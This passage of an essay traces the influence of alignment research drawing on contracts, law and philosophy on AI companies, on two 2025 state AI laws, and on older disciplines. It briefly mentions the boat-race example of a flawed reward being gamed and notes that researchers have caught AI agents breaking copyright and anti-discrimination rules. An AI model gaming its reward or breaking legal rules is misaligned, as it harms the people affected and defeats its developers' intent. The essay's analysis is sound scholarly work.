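AI companies had contact with this work from the start. Hadfield-Menell listed OpenAI among his affiliations on his 2018 paper with Hadfield, and the paper's entry in an online library of working papers lists OpenAI for Hadfield too. DeepMind presented Gabriel's 2020 paper on its research site. Two of Stanczak's co-authors gave Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and another moved to Anthropic after doing the work. The legal survey lists no AI company among its authors' affiliations.

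Some of the documented influence runs from the companies to the academics. In May 2018 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who wrote *AI Alignment and Incomplete Contracting* (2018), prepared conference slides that are posted on the website of Arizona State University's law school. They used the boat race to illustrate the problem of designing rewards, and credited OpenAI's post by Clark and Amodei.

It's much harder to show that a bridging paper changed how a company trains a model. Good evidence would be a training document that cites the paper, or a statement from the people who wrote the document about where they got an idea. The fact that a company employs one of the paper's authors isn't enough, since large companies employ people with many views and ignore most of those views.

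Public-input exercises are a good test of whether AI companies used these papers. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on Collective Constitutional AI, which used principles gathered from members of the public, and OpenAI sought public views on its models' behaviour in 2025. Both resemble Gabriel's suggestion that people could choose principles by voting and debate, and Conitzer and colleagues' advice about choosing who gives feedback. But Conitzer and colleagues' 2024 paper mentioned laboratories that had already tried asking the public, so it can't have prompted those early attempts. Gabriel's paper came early enough, but any company could instead have copied the long tradition of opinion polls and citizens' assemblies.

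It is also uncertain how much these exercises matter, because a company can consult people and still decide privately what to do with their answers. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* counts them among noteworthy efforts to broaden alignment, but says that companies' choices about the principles in a constitution or model specification are often opaque and lack enough public input.

Shared vocabulary is also weak evidence of influence. If a company's rules require a model to obey its "principals", the word could have come from the contract paper, agency law or any economics textbook. An instruction to follow the law is even weaker evidence, because a company has its own legal reasons to give it. Sometimes it is a later author who draws the connection. Stanczak and colleagues classify Constitutional AI and model cards as "contractual alignment", but they did so years after both were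 invented, and this doesn't show that the inventors of either were thinking about contracts.

### One clause in two state laws

Two American AI safety laws from 2025, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, have wording that looks close to the proposals for law-following AI. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, both refer to the risk that a frontier model (one of the most capable models) engages in conduct that "would constitute the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human had committed it.

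An AI system can't commit a crime under present law, so a clause about "crimes by AI" might cover nothing. The comparison with a human let the legislators use existing definitions of crimes without making the system a legal person. But it also raises the problem of intent, since anyone who applies the clause to a death has to decide what the imaginary human was thinking.

The clause is much narrower than O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal. It names four crimes, leaving out copyright infringement and illegal discrimination, two of the areas in which researchers have caught AI agents breaking rules. It also describes a risk, which doesn't by itself require a model to refuse illegal orders.

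The survey says only that the two laws "offer some support" for designing AI systems to follow legal rules, and it calls the lack of wider institutional support regrettable. It doesn't claim that legislators got the wording from alignment research. The timing makes this possible, because O'Keefe began posting about law-following AI in 2022. But a lawyer who had never heard of alignment could have written the same clause, since comparing an unfamiliar actor with a person is an obvious thing to do. Testimony, a bill analysis or a statement by one of the drafters could show where the wording came from.

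### Did the older disciplines take up alignment?

Legal scholars had early access to the contract paper. The University of Southern California put it in its series of legal research papers in April 2018, the month of its release. The slides from that May opened with a question lawyers would recognise, "How should we regulate AI?", then turned to how engineers could build systems that work with human norms. They also included a call for a social science research programme alongside the engineering one. In January 2024 a website on the theory of private law posted Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's abstract, which shows that someone noticed the paper but is little evidence that anyone used it.

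Lawyers' own writing is better evidence. Kolt, O'Keefe, Caputo and Boeglin all wrote long arguments about alignment that rely on legal doctrine and do much more than note a parallel between the two fields. They then worked together on the survey.

Philosophers have begun to teach and criticise the subject as well as contribute to it. LaCroix, who with Bengio reversed the contract comparison in 2020, published a 354-page philosophical introduction to value alignment in 2025. Humphreys (2026) reviewed it in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. The book's length suggests that its publisher expected people to teach courses on the topic.

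Some of the attention is hostile, though a citation count would record it as a success. In *Desired behaviors* (*AI and Society*), Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) treat alignment as a new kind of machine-learning ethics and object to its focus on control. They argue that this focus makes people less able to reach substantive ethical judgements or to decide politically how to live with AI. Gabriel hoped for roughly the opposite when he separated the normative problem from the technical one.

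Economists are the hardest group to classify. Several of them advised Carlier and Davidson in 2020, and Yoo and Giannetti have since applied a standard contract model to AI developers. But some of the economics most relevant to alignment doesn't concern AI. Francetich and Schipper study a buyer who has overlooked some of her suppliers' possible costs, a problem that would interest economists regardless of AI. Alignment researchers can use the result, but they won't find it by searching for "alignment".
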